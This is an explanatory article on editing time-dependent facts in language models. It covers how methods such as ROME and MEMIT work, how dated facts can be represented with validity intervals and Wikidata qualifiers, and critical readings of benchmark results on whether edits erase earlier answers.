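# Editing time-dependent facts in language models

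## What does editing a fact in a language model mean?

Knowledge editing means changing one fact in a language model after training without affecting the rest of what the model does. A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts it to predict each next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and it learns facts in the process. For example, a model trained on enough sentences about France will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". People don't enter these facts by hand, so they can't look one up and overwrite it as they could in a database. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed the research in *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* and concluded that how and why models acquire or forget knowledge was still largely unexplored.

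### Why a model's knowledge stops

A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. After release, its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed. Meta's model card for Llama 3 lists a knowledge cutoff of March 2023 for the version with 8 billion weights and December 2023 for the version with 70 billion. Meta released both in April 2024, so the smaller model was already about a year out of date at release.

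A single cutoff month describes the limit of a model's knowledge only roughly. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular source often ends at a very different time from the reported cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the event dates at which their answers got worse. Llama 3.1 had one such date, at about October 2023. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two, in February 2023 and December 2024, and its declared cutoff was January 2025. Anyone who wants to edit a fact that changed near the cutoff therefore has to check first which answer the model gives.

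Retraining the whole model would move the boundary, but it is very expensive. A common, cheaper remedy is to look up current documents and add them to the prompt. However, Pęzik and colleagues point out that even a model with a search tool may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date. Editing instead changes the model's weights, or something attached to them.

### Triples and edits

Researchers who study model editing usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. "Paris is the capital of France" becomes (France, capital, Paris). They test whether a model holds a triple by turning the subject and relation into a question or an unfinished sentence and checking whether the model supplies the object.

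An edit keeps a fact's subject s and relation r but replaces its object o with a new object o*, which is written in the literature as (s, r, o → o*). For example, Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as US president on 20 January 2025. The training text of the smaller Llama 3 ended while Biden was in office, so updating that model requires the edit (United States, president, Joe Biden → Donald Trump), which doesn't include a date for either president.

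### Where the model keeps the fact

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the state of each token on its own. For token *i* at layer *l*:

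$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *a* is the attention's contribution and *m* is the MLP's. The model computes its prediction for the next token from the last token's final state. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the state at "States" in "United States" can reflect the words before it but nothing after it.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which of these states matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements and recorded every hidden state. In a second run they added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one clean state at a time. Restoring just the state at the subject's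 last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. Most of the effect at that position came from MLP blocks. Restoring one MLP's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

From this, Meng and colleagues inferred that the MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. Methods that find such layers and change their weights are called locate-and-edit methods. The first one relevant here is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues developed themselves.

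### How ROME rewrites a fact

An MLP block contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into an intermediate vector, and the second turns that vector into the block's output. ROME treats the second matrix, *W*, as a memory that stores pairs of input vectors, called keys, and output vectors, called values. For each stored key *k* and its value *v*, *Wk* is approximately *v*. These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention. ROME edits the fact by changing *W* so that it returns a new value for one key.

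1. **Find the key.** Feed the model text that ends in "United States" and read the vector that enters *W* at the subject's last token. What stands before the name alters this vector a little, so ROME averages it over 50 short random openings. The result, k*, is the edit key.
2. **Find the value.** Search for a vector v* which, when it replaces the output of *W* at that token, makes the model complete "The president of the United States is" with "Donald Trump". The search works by gradient descent, that is, by many small improving steps, and the weights do not move while it runs. A second term in the objective penalises any change in how the model completes "United States is a", so that the country remains a country.
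3. **Change the matrix.** Replace *W* with a matrix that returns v* for k* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix *C* describes how keys typically vary, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives v*, because the denominator cancels and leaves *Wk** + (v* − *Wk**). The change to the matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ*k*, which is small for most unrelated subjects and close to its value at k* for any key that nearly matches k*.

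The edit key therefore represents only the subject. The relation, and the date if there is one, affect the edit only through the prompt ROME uses to search for v*.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts. Among the limits it lists are that ROME edits one fact at a time and in only one direction. For example, changing how a model completes "The president of the United States is" does not change how it completes a sentence that begins with Trump and should end with his office.

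### Other ways to edit

MEMIT, introduced by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J. ROME requires the matrix to return exactly v*, while MEMIT finds the best overall fit, a difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new object 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME applied repeatedly. MEMIT's definition of a valid batch does not allow two requests with the same subject and relation but different objects. For example, a batch of plain triples cannot include both Biden and Trump as president of the United States.

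AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), adds a safeguard to MEMIT's update. It uses the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia triples as a sample of what the model should retain. It then projects the weight change onto their null space, the directions in which those keys have almost no component, so the edited matrix returns almost the same values for those keys as before.

MEND starts from ordinary fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning on a single example tends to spoil other answers, so Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trained small auxiliary networks in advance to turn the raw fine-tuning step into a more targeted one. *LoRA* (2021) describes a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer resources and is meant for general use rather than editing. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices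 *B* and *A*, so the layer uses W₀ + *BA*.

Some methods store edits in an external memory and leave the original weights unchanged. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents SERAC, which keeps the edits in a list. A classifier predicts whether a new question falls within the scope of any edit. If it does, a second, smaller model answers with that edit as part of its input; otherwise the base model answers. GRACE attaches a table of keys and values to one layer and applies a stored value when an incoming vector is close enough to that value's key. WISE sends a question either to the original weights or to a trainable side memory that holds the edits.

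Most of these methods need access to a model's internals, so the experiments are limited to open models, mostly with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The results may not hold for the far larger models that most people use.

### The usual tests

How does anyone know that an edit has worked? Mitchell and colleagues, in the MEND paper, explained the standard criteria with a model trained in 2019 that still takes Theresa May for the British prime minister. After an edit to Boris Johnson, the model should answer "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with Johnson. This is success, which other papers call reliability or efficacy. It should also say Johnson in reply to "Who is the UK PM?", the paraphrase test, also called generality or generalisation. And its answer to "What team does Messi play for?" should stay what it was, which is locality, or specificity. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, put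 all of this into one line. Writing *f* for the model and y* for the new answer:

$$f_{\text{edited}}(x) = \begin{cases} y^{*} & \text{if } x \text{ is the edit prompt or a paraphrase of it,}\\ f_{\text{original}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is an unrelated question.}\end{cases}$$

Methods fail these tests in different ways. When Fang, Xie and Ran made 1,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, ROME had only 3% success. GRACE reached 99% success and perfect locality but only 5% on paraphrases, because reworded questions were seldom close enough to a stored key. AlphaEdit had 97% success and 92% on paraphrases, but its locality fell to 74%.

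Neither line of the formula covers the question "Who was the British prime minister in 2018?" Its correct answer differs from that of the edit prompt, so it isn't a paraphrase, but it is still related to the prompt. A model could pass every test above no matter how it answers this question.

The scoring includes the replaced answer only as one the edited model should no longer prefer. CounterFact, the test set that came with ROME, counts an edit as successful when the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The old object is the right answer only in the locality questions, which are about neighbouring subjects. By these measures ROME looked nearly flawless for single edits to GPT-2 XL: 100.0% success, 96.4% on paraphrases, and 75.4% on the locality questions, where the unedited model had scored 78.1%. The harder test set for SERAC includes the item "True or False: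 Theresa May is the UK PM", to which the edited model has to reply "false".

### Correcting an error and updating a fact

In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reviewed the existing criteria and found that no earlier work had examined what happens to the knowledge being edited. They attributed this gap to confusion between two reasons for editing.

One reason to edit a fact is that the model is wrong. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. Millikan was never an astronomer by profession, so a correction can discard the old answer without losing anything. The other reason is that the fact has changed. Biden was president for four years, and "Joe Biden" remains the right answer to any question about who was president in those years. Yin and colleagues call the first case knowledge correction and the second knowledge updating, and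 argue that an update should leave the earlier answer available. Both cases are written in the same form, as in (Robert Millikan, field, astronomy → physics) and (United States, president, Joe Biden → Donald Trump), so the notation doesn't distinguish them. CounterFact fits neither case because its edits are deliberate falsehoods, such as changing Pierre Curie's field to medicine. Doing well on them doesn't show whether a method keeps an earlier answer that was true.

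*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the handover from Biden to Trump to show what an update requires. The updated model has to handle dated questions, which name a time, undated questions, which don't, and relative questions, which use a word such as "previous" to place the answer in time.

| Question | Kind | Right answer before the handover | Right answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
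| Who was president of the United States in 2023? | Dated | Joe Biden | Joe Biden |
| Who is the president of the United States? | Undated | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| Who was the previous president of the United States? | Relative | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |

Now that Trump has succeeded Biden, a good edit has to change the answer to the undated question from Biden to Trump and the answer to the relative question from Trump to Biden, while leaving the answer to the dated question alone. A model that answers "Donald Trump" to all three gets only one right, as does the unedited model. The year in the dated question matters because Trump also held the office from 2017 to 2021. A model that always answers "Donald Trump" would get a question about 2019 right without having kept any history.

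## What is lost when a dated fact is written as a triple?

The triples (United States, president, Joe Biden) and (United States, president, Donald Trump) have both been true at different times, but without dates they look like a contradiction, and nothing shows which came first or when the change happened. An edit from one to the other puts them in order but still doesn't give the date of the change, which is needed to tell which questions should get the new answer and which should get the old one.

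### Adding a start and an end

The usual repair is to add two dates. Yin and colleagues write a time-dependent fact as (s, r, o, start, end) and leave the end empty while the fact is still true. Zhao, Pang and colleagues, in *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models*, use the same five parts. They count the start date as inside the period and the end date as outside it, written [start, end). This period is the fact's validity interval, and the successive facts for one subject and relation form a fact chain. For the US presidency since 2017, Zhao and colleagues give this chain:

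| President | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 20 January 2017 | 20 January 2021 |
| Joe Biden | 20 January 2021 | 20 January 2025 |
| Donald Trump | 20 January 2025 | – |

If an interval included both its start and end dates, the United States would have had two presidents on 20 January 2025. The [start, end) convention excludes the end date, so only Trump counts as president that day, although Biden held the office until noon. The convention is easy to get wrong. The example that illustrates MTKE, the dataset of Zhao and colleagues, lists Joe Biden as the answer for that date, which contradicts their own definition of the interval.

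Let *K* be a collection of such five-part facts. The right answers to a question about subject *s* and relation *r* at time *t* are then

$$A(s,r,t)=\{\,o : (s,r,o,t_{\text{start}},t_{\text{end}})\in K,\;\; t_{\text{start}}\le t<t_{\text{end}}\,\}$$

An empty end date sets no upper limit on *t*, at least up to the day someone last checked the fact. Deleting both dates from every fact turns *K* back into a collection of triples, so *A* can no longer depend on *t*. The editing format also assumes that *A* contains exactly one object, although in real fact chains it can contain none or several.

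Updating a dated fact takes two steps, although it looks like a single replacement in both papers' notation, (s, r, o, start, end) → (s, r, o*, start*, end*). Before the handover, Biden's fact has an empty end. The update fills in that end and adds a new fact for Trump with its own start. Whoever makes the edit therefore has to know the new object, its start date, and the old object's end date, if it has ended. The two dates coincide in an ordinary handover, so it is easy to overlook that they are separate pieces of information.

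### How Wikidata dates its statements

Wikidata, the database from which Huang and colleagues built their test set TimeConflict, attaches dates to triples as qualifiers. According to Wikidata's *Help:Dates*, start time (P580) and end time (P582) mark the period in which a statement was true, and point in time (P585) marks a single moment. Some relations always need a date. For example, a head-of-state statement should always have a start time, according to *Help:Property constraints portal/Required qualifiers*.

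A point in time can't simply replace an interval, because it shows when a fact applied but not for how long. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* gives the example of a school with one student count from 2012 and another from 2021. Those counts don't establish how many students the school had in 2016.

Wikidata also ranks the values of a statement. In a list of a city's mayors, the current mayor gets the "preferred" rank, and former mayors stay in the list with their start and end dates. The "deprecated" rank is for errors and for claims that were never true, such as the Earth being the centre of the cosmos. Under these rules, the claim that Robert Millikan was an astronomer would be deprecated, while Biden's presidency would stay listed with an end date.

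A short Wikidata query returns only the best-ranked values, without dates, which is roughly what a triple contains. This does no harm in Wikidata, because a longer query can still return every value with its rank and qualifiers. A knowledge edit in triple form leaves out that additional information.

### Returns, vacancies and shared positions

Trump's return gives one object two validity intervals. Without dates, his two terms become the same triple, so the three facts in the chain above shrink to two triples. "Who was president before Trump?" then has two right answers, Barack Obama for the first term and Joe Biden for the second. For a model whose knowledge ends in 2022, the edit from Biden to Trump also looks the same as undoing the 2021 handover. The triple doesn't show that Trump's new term comes after Biden's, or that Biden's term remains a fact about the past.

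When an office is vacant, no object fits the triple. In Huang and colleagues' record for Toronto, John Tory is head of government until 15 February 2023 and Olivia Chow from 12 July 2023. According to these dates, the answer to "Who was mayor of Toronto in May 2023?" is nobody, even if someone was carrying out the mayor's duties. The edit (Toronto, mayor, John Tory → Olivia Chow) leaves out the gap of almost five months, and a model that learned only the order of the two names would have to guess one of them.

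A vacancy also has to be recorded explicitly, because an empty field could just mean that nobody has looked. Wikidata has a special "no value" entry for this purpose and gives the example of Elizabeth I, who had no children. A triple requires an object, so an editor who wants to teach a model about the vacancy has to invent one, such as the word "nobody", and still needs dates to keep it from becoming the answer for other years.

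In other cases, several objects are true at once. A later version of Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* mentions a software project with two or more current developers, all of whom can have the preferred rank. Suppose Ann develops a program and Ben joins her. The edit (program, developer, Ann → Ben) would be right if Ben had replaced Ann, but here it removes a current developer, because the arrow can't mark an addition.

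Researchers often build their data in ways that avoid overlaps. Yin and colleagues use a heuristic algorithm to keep the intervals in each chain from overlapping. Each date then has at most one answer, but this leaves out people with two employers or two offices at once. In TimeConflict, 1,519 of the 22,708 records concern awards. Huang and colleagues pair each new object with the most recent different one before it, so a newer award is treated as the current answer and an older award as the earlier one, even though a person who wins a second award still holds the first.

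### When nothing changes except the end date

Toronto voters re-elected Olivia Chow on 26 October 2026 (Fox, 2026, *Olivia Chow gets second term as Toronto mayor*), so she is still mayor in December 2026. Written as a triple, this update is (Toronto, mayor, Olivia Chow → Olivia Chow), which changes nothing. But the re-election extends the period for which the answer is known to be right. Someone who knew only about her first term could not have known that she would be mayor in December.

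Yin and colleagues treat changing a fact's end date while keeping its object as a separate kind of edit. In their example, Biden's presidency starts in 2021, and the edit changes its end date from 2022 to 2023.

Whether the two terms should form one interval or two depends on the question. Temporal databases, which store facts with their dates, often merge adjoining intervals that have the same value, which is called coalescing. If Chow's terms are merged, she has one interval that began in July 2023, and the previous mayor is Tory. If the terms stay separate, the mayor in the previous term is Chow herself. Questions about the "previous mayor" and the "mayor in the previous term" therefore have different answers, though both are relative and concern the same subject and relation.

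### How exact is the date?

The answer to a question about a year can change during that year. "Who was president of the United States in 2025?" has two right answers, Biden until January 20 and Trump from then on. Zhao and colleagues use this case to argue that years alone are too coarse. With the intervals [2021, 2025) for Biden and [2025, –) for Trump, the formula returns only Trump for 2025. For the mayor of Toronto in 2023, a complete answer would name Tory and Chow and mention the vacancy between them.

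More exact dates help only if both facts have them. In some MTKE cases, the earlier fact is dated to the year and the new one to the day, such as Biden from 2021 to 2025 and Trump from 20 January 2025. This notation creates a false 19-day gap between their presidencies if "2025" means the start of the year, or a false overlap of more than eleven months if it means the end.

Wikidata handles this by storing a precision with each date, so that "2023", "May 2023" and "12 May 2023" remain different entries. It also has qualifiers for the earliest and latest possible date of an event and for approximate dates. Some dates are still recorded too precisely. In February 2022 the database contained 23,879 birth dates on 1 January and 10,999 on 2 January. One reason is that some other databases store a bare year as 1 January of that year. An edit that treated such a date as exact could move a change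 that happened in autumn to 1 January, and every question about the months between would get the wrong answer.

### A record and the races behind it

Sporting records make it easier to separate facts that expire from facts that don't. According to World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026), Sabastian Sawe of Kenya won the London Marathon on 26 April 2026 in 1:59:30. That took 65 seconds off the men's world record of 2:00:35, which Kelvin Kiptum had set in Chicago on 8 October 2023.

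As triples, this is two edits:

- (men's marathon, record holder, Kelvin Kiptum → Sabastian Sawe)
- (men's marathon, record time, 2:00:35 → 1:59:30)

The edits to the record holder and the record time have to happen together. A model that received only the first edit would pair Sawe's name with Kiptum's time, a combination that was never true. The two facts are valid for the same period, but separate triples don't show this.

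Kiptum's 2:00:35 is no longer the world record, but he did run it in Chicago on that day, and no later race can change that. A Wikidata editor could give the run a point in time and the record a start and an end. An edit that erased Kiptum's time from a model, or made the model credit the Chicago race to Sawe, would damage a fact that is still true.

A runner can also beat the old record without becoming the holder. World Athletics' *In his words* (2026) notes that in London, Yomif Kejelcha (1:59:41) and Jacob Kiplimo (2:00:28) also beat the previous record. Neither became the holder, because Sawe finished ahead of both.

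A record's holder and result don't always change together, either. In March 2026 the pole vaulter Mondo Duplantis raised his own record by one centimetre, to 6.31 metres, which changed the height but not the holder. Ten days later Devynne Charlton equalled her 2024 record in the indoor 60 metres hurdles, running 7.65 seconds. The holder and the time stayed the same, but the list of performances at that time gained an entry.

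### When a fact held and when someone recorded it

World Athletics announced on 23 July 2026 that it had ratified Sawe's record, almost three months after the race. Researchers on temporal databases have names for the two kinds of date involved. Valid time is when a fact holds in the world. Transaction time is when a database contains it. Imagine a database that lists only ratified records and that its staff updated on the day of the announcement:

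| Holder | Record from | Record until | In the database from | In the database until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin Kiptum | 8 October 2023 | – | before 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Kelvin Kiptum | 8 October 2023 | 26 April 2026 | 23 July 2026 | – |
| Sabastian Sawe | 26 April 2026 | – | 23 July 2026 | – |

If someone had asked this database on 1 July who held the record on 1 June, it would have returned Kiptum. The same question on 1 August would return Sawe, because the database's information about 1 June was updated in between. The database keeps the superseded row, so it can also reproduce the answer it would have given in July.

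Wiki Education's *Checking an item's history* explains that Wikidata keeps every edit made to an item, with its date and the editor's name. The date of an edit can be years away from the start time given in the statement.

For editing, the distinction matters most when someone corrects a record of the past. Suppose Ann becomes mayor of a town on 1 January and Ben replaces her on 1 June. If Ann resigned, she remains the right answer for March. But if a court ruled on 1 June that the vote count was wrong and that Ben had been the lawful mayor since January, the answer for March changes to Ben. Wikidata provides for such cases by listing an invalidated election result among the reasons to deprecate a value.

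The resignation and the ruling both lead to the same edit on the same day, (town, mayor, Ann → Ben). But the answer for March should be kept after the resignation and replaced after the ruling, so a method that always preserves or always overwrites the earlier answer would get one of the two cases wrong. If only a date was wrong, for example because Ann had started on 3 January, the triple contains no date to correct.

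A model's weights have no edit history of this kind. The date of an edit is a transaction time, and it shouldn't affect the dates in the fact itself. If an engineer adds Chow to an old model in December 2026, the model should still give July 2023 as the start of her term.

### What "current" means

When a question has no date, the time *t* in the formula is the day someone asks it. The answer to "Who is the mayor of Toronto?" was Tory in January 2023 and is Chow in December 2026. In May 2023, the question had no answer. Answers to relative questions change in the same way, as the answer to "Who was the previous president?" did when Trump succeeded Biden.

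A model's fixed weights don't track the date, so unless the prompt supplies it, the model has to answer an undated question as if it were asked at some particular time. That time may be closer to its knowledge cutoff than to the day of the question. If an edit adds "the current president is Donald Trump", that statement will become false when the next president takes office, whereas "Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025" will stay true. But answering a question about the present also requires knowing whether his term has ended.

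### What one update should change

The marathon record shows how many answers depend on a single change. Take a model whose knowledge is complete up to early April 2026 and update it with Sawe's record. For questions asked after ratification, these are the answers to expect:

| Question | Answer before the update | Right answer after it | Change or stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the men's marathon world record? | Kelvin Kiptum | Sabastian Sawe | Change |
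| What is the record time? | 2:00:35 | 1:59:30 | Change |
| Who was the previous record holder? | The holder before Kiptum | Kelvin Kiptum | Change |
| When did Kiptum's record end? | It has not ended | 26 April 2026 | Change |
| Who held the record in June 2026? | Kelvin Kiptum, if the model assumes that nothing has changed | Sabastian Sawe | Change |
| Who held the record during 2026? | Kelvin Kiptum | Kiptum until 26 April, then Sawe | Add to the answer |
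| Who held the record in June 2024? | Kelvin Kiptum | Kelvin Kiptum | Stay |
| What time did Kiptum run in Chicago in October 2023? | 2:00:35 | 2:00:35 | Stay |
| Who holds the men's pole vault world record? | Mondo Duplantis | Mondo Duplantis | Stay |

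## Does an ordinary edit erase the earlier answer?

After most ordinary edits, the small open models that researchers have tested stop giving the earlier answer, even when a question names the right years. Yin and colleagues first reported this in December 2023, in a paper for the 2024 AAAI conference. Their test, AToKe (Assessment of Temporal Knowledge Editing), uses GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Its scores for the earlier answers are close to zero after the edits, but they don't include how often GPT-J gave those answers before, so it is hard to tell how much the edits destroyed.

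### How AToKe works

Yin and colleagues took facts with start and end years from YAGO, a knowledge base that draws on Wikipedia and other sources, and sorted them into 169,996 fact chains. They questioned GPT-J and removed the chains it failed to recall, which left 8,820. The edits started from the latest fact that GPT-J recalled in each chain.

The real data end in 2022, so Yin and colleagues added an invented successor to the end of every chain to give even later models something new to learn. Each successor is the same kind of object as the real ones, such as another football club, and has a random but plausible time period.

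Arvid-pku, in *ATOKE*, the dataset's page on GitHub, gives the record of the footballer Billy Wrigglesworth as an example:

| Club | Years | Role in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester United | 1937–1947 | Latest fact that GPT-J recalled |
| Southampton | 1947–1948 | New answer in the first edit |
| Arsenal | 1948–1953 | New answer in the second edit |

Arsenal comes last in the chain, so it should be the invented successor.

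AToKe has three tasks:

- One edit (AToKe-SE). The edit replaces Manchester United with Southampton, and the questions cover both clubs.
- Successive edits (AToKe-ME). The edits continue through the chain, here to Arsenal, with questions after each edit and again at the end.
- An extension (AToKe-EE). The object stays the same and only its end year moves, so there is no earlier answer to ask about.

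Five scores measure the share of right answers. After the first edit to Wrigglesworth's record, they use these prompts:

| Score | What it covers | Prompt to complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES | Current answer, dated | "From 1947 to 1948, Billy Wrigglesworth is a player of" | Southampton |
| CES-P | The same, reworded | "From 1947 to 1948, Billy Wrigglesworth plays for" | Southampton |
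| CRS | Current answer, undated or relative | "Billy Wrigglesworth's team is" | Southampton |
| HES | Earlier answer, dated | "From 1937 to 1947, Billy Wrigglesworth's team was" | Manchester United |
| HRS | Earlier answer, relative | "Billy Wrigglesworth used to play for" | Manchester United |

"Current" here only means the newest fact in the edit. Wrigglesworth left Southampton in 1948, so it would be odd to name it as his team today. For the HRS prompt, the only listed answer after the second edit is Southampton, although Manchester United would also truthfully complete "used to play for".

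### What the edited model answered

The CES prompt in the table was also used to make the edit. The standard version of these methods would have used "Billy Wrigglesworth's team is", but Yin and colleagues added the years for every method, so the edit included the period in which the new answer was true.

These are the results after one edit, in per cent:

| Method | CES | CES-P | CRS | HES | HRS |
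|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 5.73 | 5.69 | 5.34 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| MEND | 80.47 | 40.56 | 32.46 | 1.73 | 0.68 |
| ROME | 99.99 | 97.01 | 81.64 | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 92.23 | 75.31 | 2.22 | 1.21 |

ROME and MEMIT install the new answer almost every time, and the edited model mostly still gives it when the question is reworded. But when the question names the earlier period, the model gives the right answer in only about one case in forty. Adding "From 1947 to 1948" to the edit prompt wasn't enough to keep the earlier answer available for other years. The paper reports only how often the model was right, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers were the new answer.

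HES was lower with successive edits, averaging 0.44% for ROME and 0.48% for MEMIT across all the edits. Yin and colleagues also asked about every earlier fact again after the last edit in each chain. No method got more than 0.27% of these questions right.

This last result is stronger evidence of loss than the single-edit scores, because some of those earlier facts came from the edits themselves. For Wrigglesworth, the first edit teaches the model that he played for Southampton from 1947 to 1948, and the second edit makes Southampton an earlier answer. Right after each edit in these chains, ROME scored 98.85% on dated questions about the new answer, but after the next edits the model could almost never answer them. ROME's formula makes this likely, because both edits use nearly the same edit key, the one for Wrigglesworth's name, and the later edit sets a new value for it.

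Yin and colleagues also concluded that relative questions are harder than dated ones, perhaps because the model has to work out the order of events. That holds for all four methods after one edit. After successive edits, MEND, ROME and MEMIT did slightly better on relative questions about the past than on dated ones, but their scores were too close to zero for the difference to mean much. ROME, for example, scored 1.17% on the relative questions (HRS) and 0.44% on the dated ones (HES).

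The extension task was the easiest, which isn't surprising because the object stays the same. ROME reached 99.93% on dated questions and 85.84% on undated ones.

### Did GPT-J know the earlier answers?

The results tables have no row for the unedited model, so they don't show how much the edits lowered GPT-J's accuracy on dated questions about the past. An HES of 2.41% would be a collapse if GPT-J had scored 90% before the edits, but only a small drop if it had scored 4%. Yin and colleagues chose starting points that GPT-J had recalled, which should have made a high initial score more likely. But they don't explain how strict this check was, and there are signs that it let through many facts that GPT-J could not reliably recall.

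In the extension task, the right answer to an undated question is the same object that GPT-J had supposedly recalled before. Yet after constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far the weights can move, GPT-J gave that answer only 3.15% of the time. Similarly, in the single-edit task, fine-tuning produced the new answer in fewer than 6% of cases, so it had replaced very few earlier answers, but HES was still only 0.06%. Either fine-tuning damaged the model's answers in general, or GPT-J rarely gave the earlier answers in the first place.

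Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-J's knowledge more strictly. They put several rewordings of each question to the unedited model. A case stayed in only if GPT-J got every question about the earlier fact right and every question about the new fact wrong. This is what remained:

| Task | Cases before filtering | Cases after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| One edit | 8,819 | 144 |
| Successive edits | 8,819 | 112 |

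Only 1.6% of the single-edit cases passed the check, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many failed each half. However, AToKe starts from the latest fact GPT-J recalled, so GPT-J should seldom have known the new answer already. Most of the rejected cases therefore probably failed because GPT-J didn't reliably know the earlier answer. HES therefore can't be read as a rate of forgetting, since the model might have answered wrongly about 1937 to 1947 even without the edit.

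### A table with the wrong label

Zhao and colleagues also compare accuracy on the full and the filtered data, in per cent:

| Task | Current answer, all cases | Current answer, filtered | Earlier answer, all cases | Earlier answer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | 99.95 | 90.97 | 20.25 | 29.86 |
| Successive edits | 99.93 | 87.50 | 23.22 | 34.82 |

The caption attributes all of these results to SPIKE, the paper's own method, which keeps edits in a separate table. But the four figures for all cases match, to two decimal places, those Yin and colleagues had already published for ROME combined with METO, their method for writing both the earlier and the new answer into the model. It is very unlikely that SPIKE produced the same four numbers by chance.

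The source of the filtered figures is less clear. If they come from SPIKE, the table uses a different method on each set of cases, so the rise from 20.25% to 29.86% doesn't measure the effect of filtering. The comparison is fair if they come from ROME with METO, which seems more likely because the filtered AToKe figures are much closer to that method's score on MTKE, the filtered dataset that Zhao and colleagues built themselves. When both facts in MTKE had dates of the same precision, ROME with METO scored 19.06% on earlier answers and SPIKE scored 85.01%.

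The number of cases that passed the filter doesn't depend on the caption. The filtered percentages also match whole numbers of cases (29.86% is 43 of 144, and 34.82% is 39 of 112). Before the edits, GPT-J had answered all the filter's questions about these earlier facts correctly. After one edit, it got 101 of the 144 wrong, even though whichever method produced that result was designed to preserve earlier facts.

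So edits do make a model lose earlier answers that it reliably knew. Plain ROME, which isn't designed to keep them, would probably lose more. On the full AToKe data, it scored 2.41% on HES, compared with 20.25% when combined with METO. But Zhao and colleagues don't report plain ROME on the filtered cases, so the size of its loss there is unknown.

### Mostly footballers

AToKe's 8,820 chains also lack variety. Zhao and colleagues found that a single relation, playsFor, makes up 83.43% of them. They count nine relations, whereas Yin and colleagues count 13. Five of the nine each make up less than 0.5% of the data. The overall scores therefore mainly measure whether GPT-J can name the right club for a player. Many of the players are about as obscure as Wrigglesworth, which could help explain why so few cases passed the filter.

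ROME preserved few earlier answers even outside the footballer cases. Its HES of 2.41% is about 213 correct answers. Even if none of these were about footballers, ROME would have got at most about 15% of the roughly 1,460 remaining cases right. That figure is an average over very different relations, so it doesn't show how well ROME preserves earlier answers about presidents or prime ministers, the examples that most papers, including Yin and colleagues', use to explain the problem.

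### Newer models

Later papers sometimes repeat AToKe's results without rerunning the experiment. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the same HES scores for ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and marks them as taken from earlier work. These scores are useful for comparison with other methods, but they don't independently confirm AToKe's results.

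Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, did run new edits, on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. They collected 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, after that model's knowledge cutoff, and included the dates in the edits. To test what happened to older knowledge, they asked 111 questions about the time before 2024. One example is who was the world's richest person in March 2014, when the edits cover who held that position in 2024 and 2025. Unlike Yin and colleagues, they also tested the unedited model. Accuracy is in per cent:

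| Model | Questions about the time before 2024 | Questions about one new fact | Multiple-choice common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.95 | 11.31 | 45.53 |
| ROME | 10.81 | 2.92 | 44.92 |
| MEMIT | 25.23 | 7.99 | 42.59 |
| WISE | 46.85 | 11.11 | 46.51 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.14 | 71.15 | 40.27 |

ROME reduced the number of right answers about the past from 51 to 12. But ROME and MEMIT also made the model worse at the new facts they were supposed to teach. The edits seem to have damaged the model's ability to answer factual questions more generally, although its multiple-choice score hardly fell. That damage probably explains some of the lost answers about the past, and the figures don't show how many, so the result doesn't clearly confirm AToKe on a newer model.

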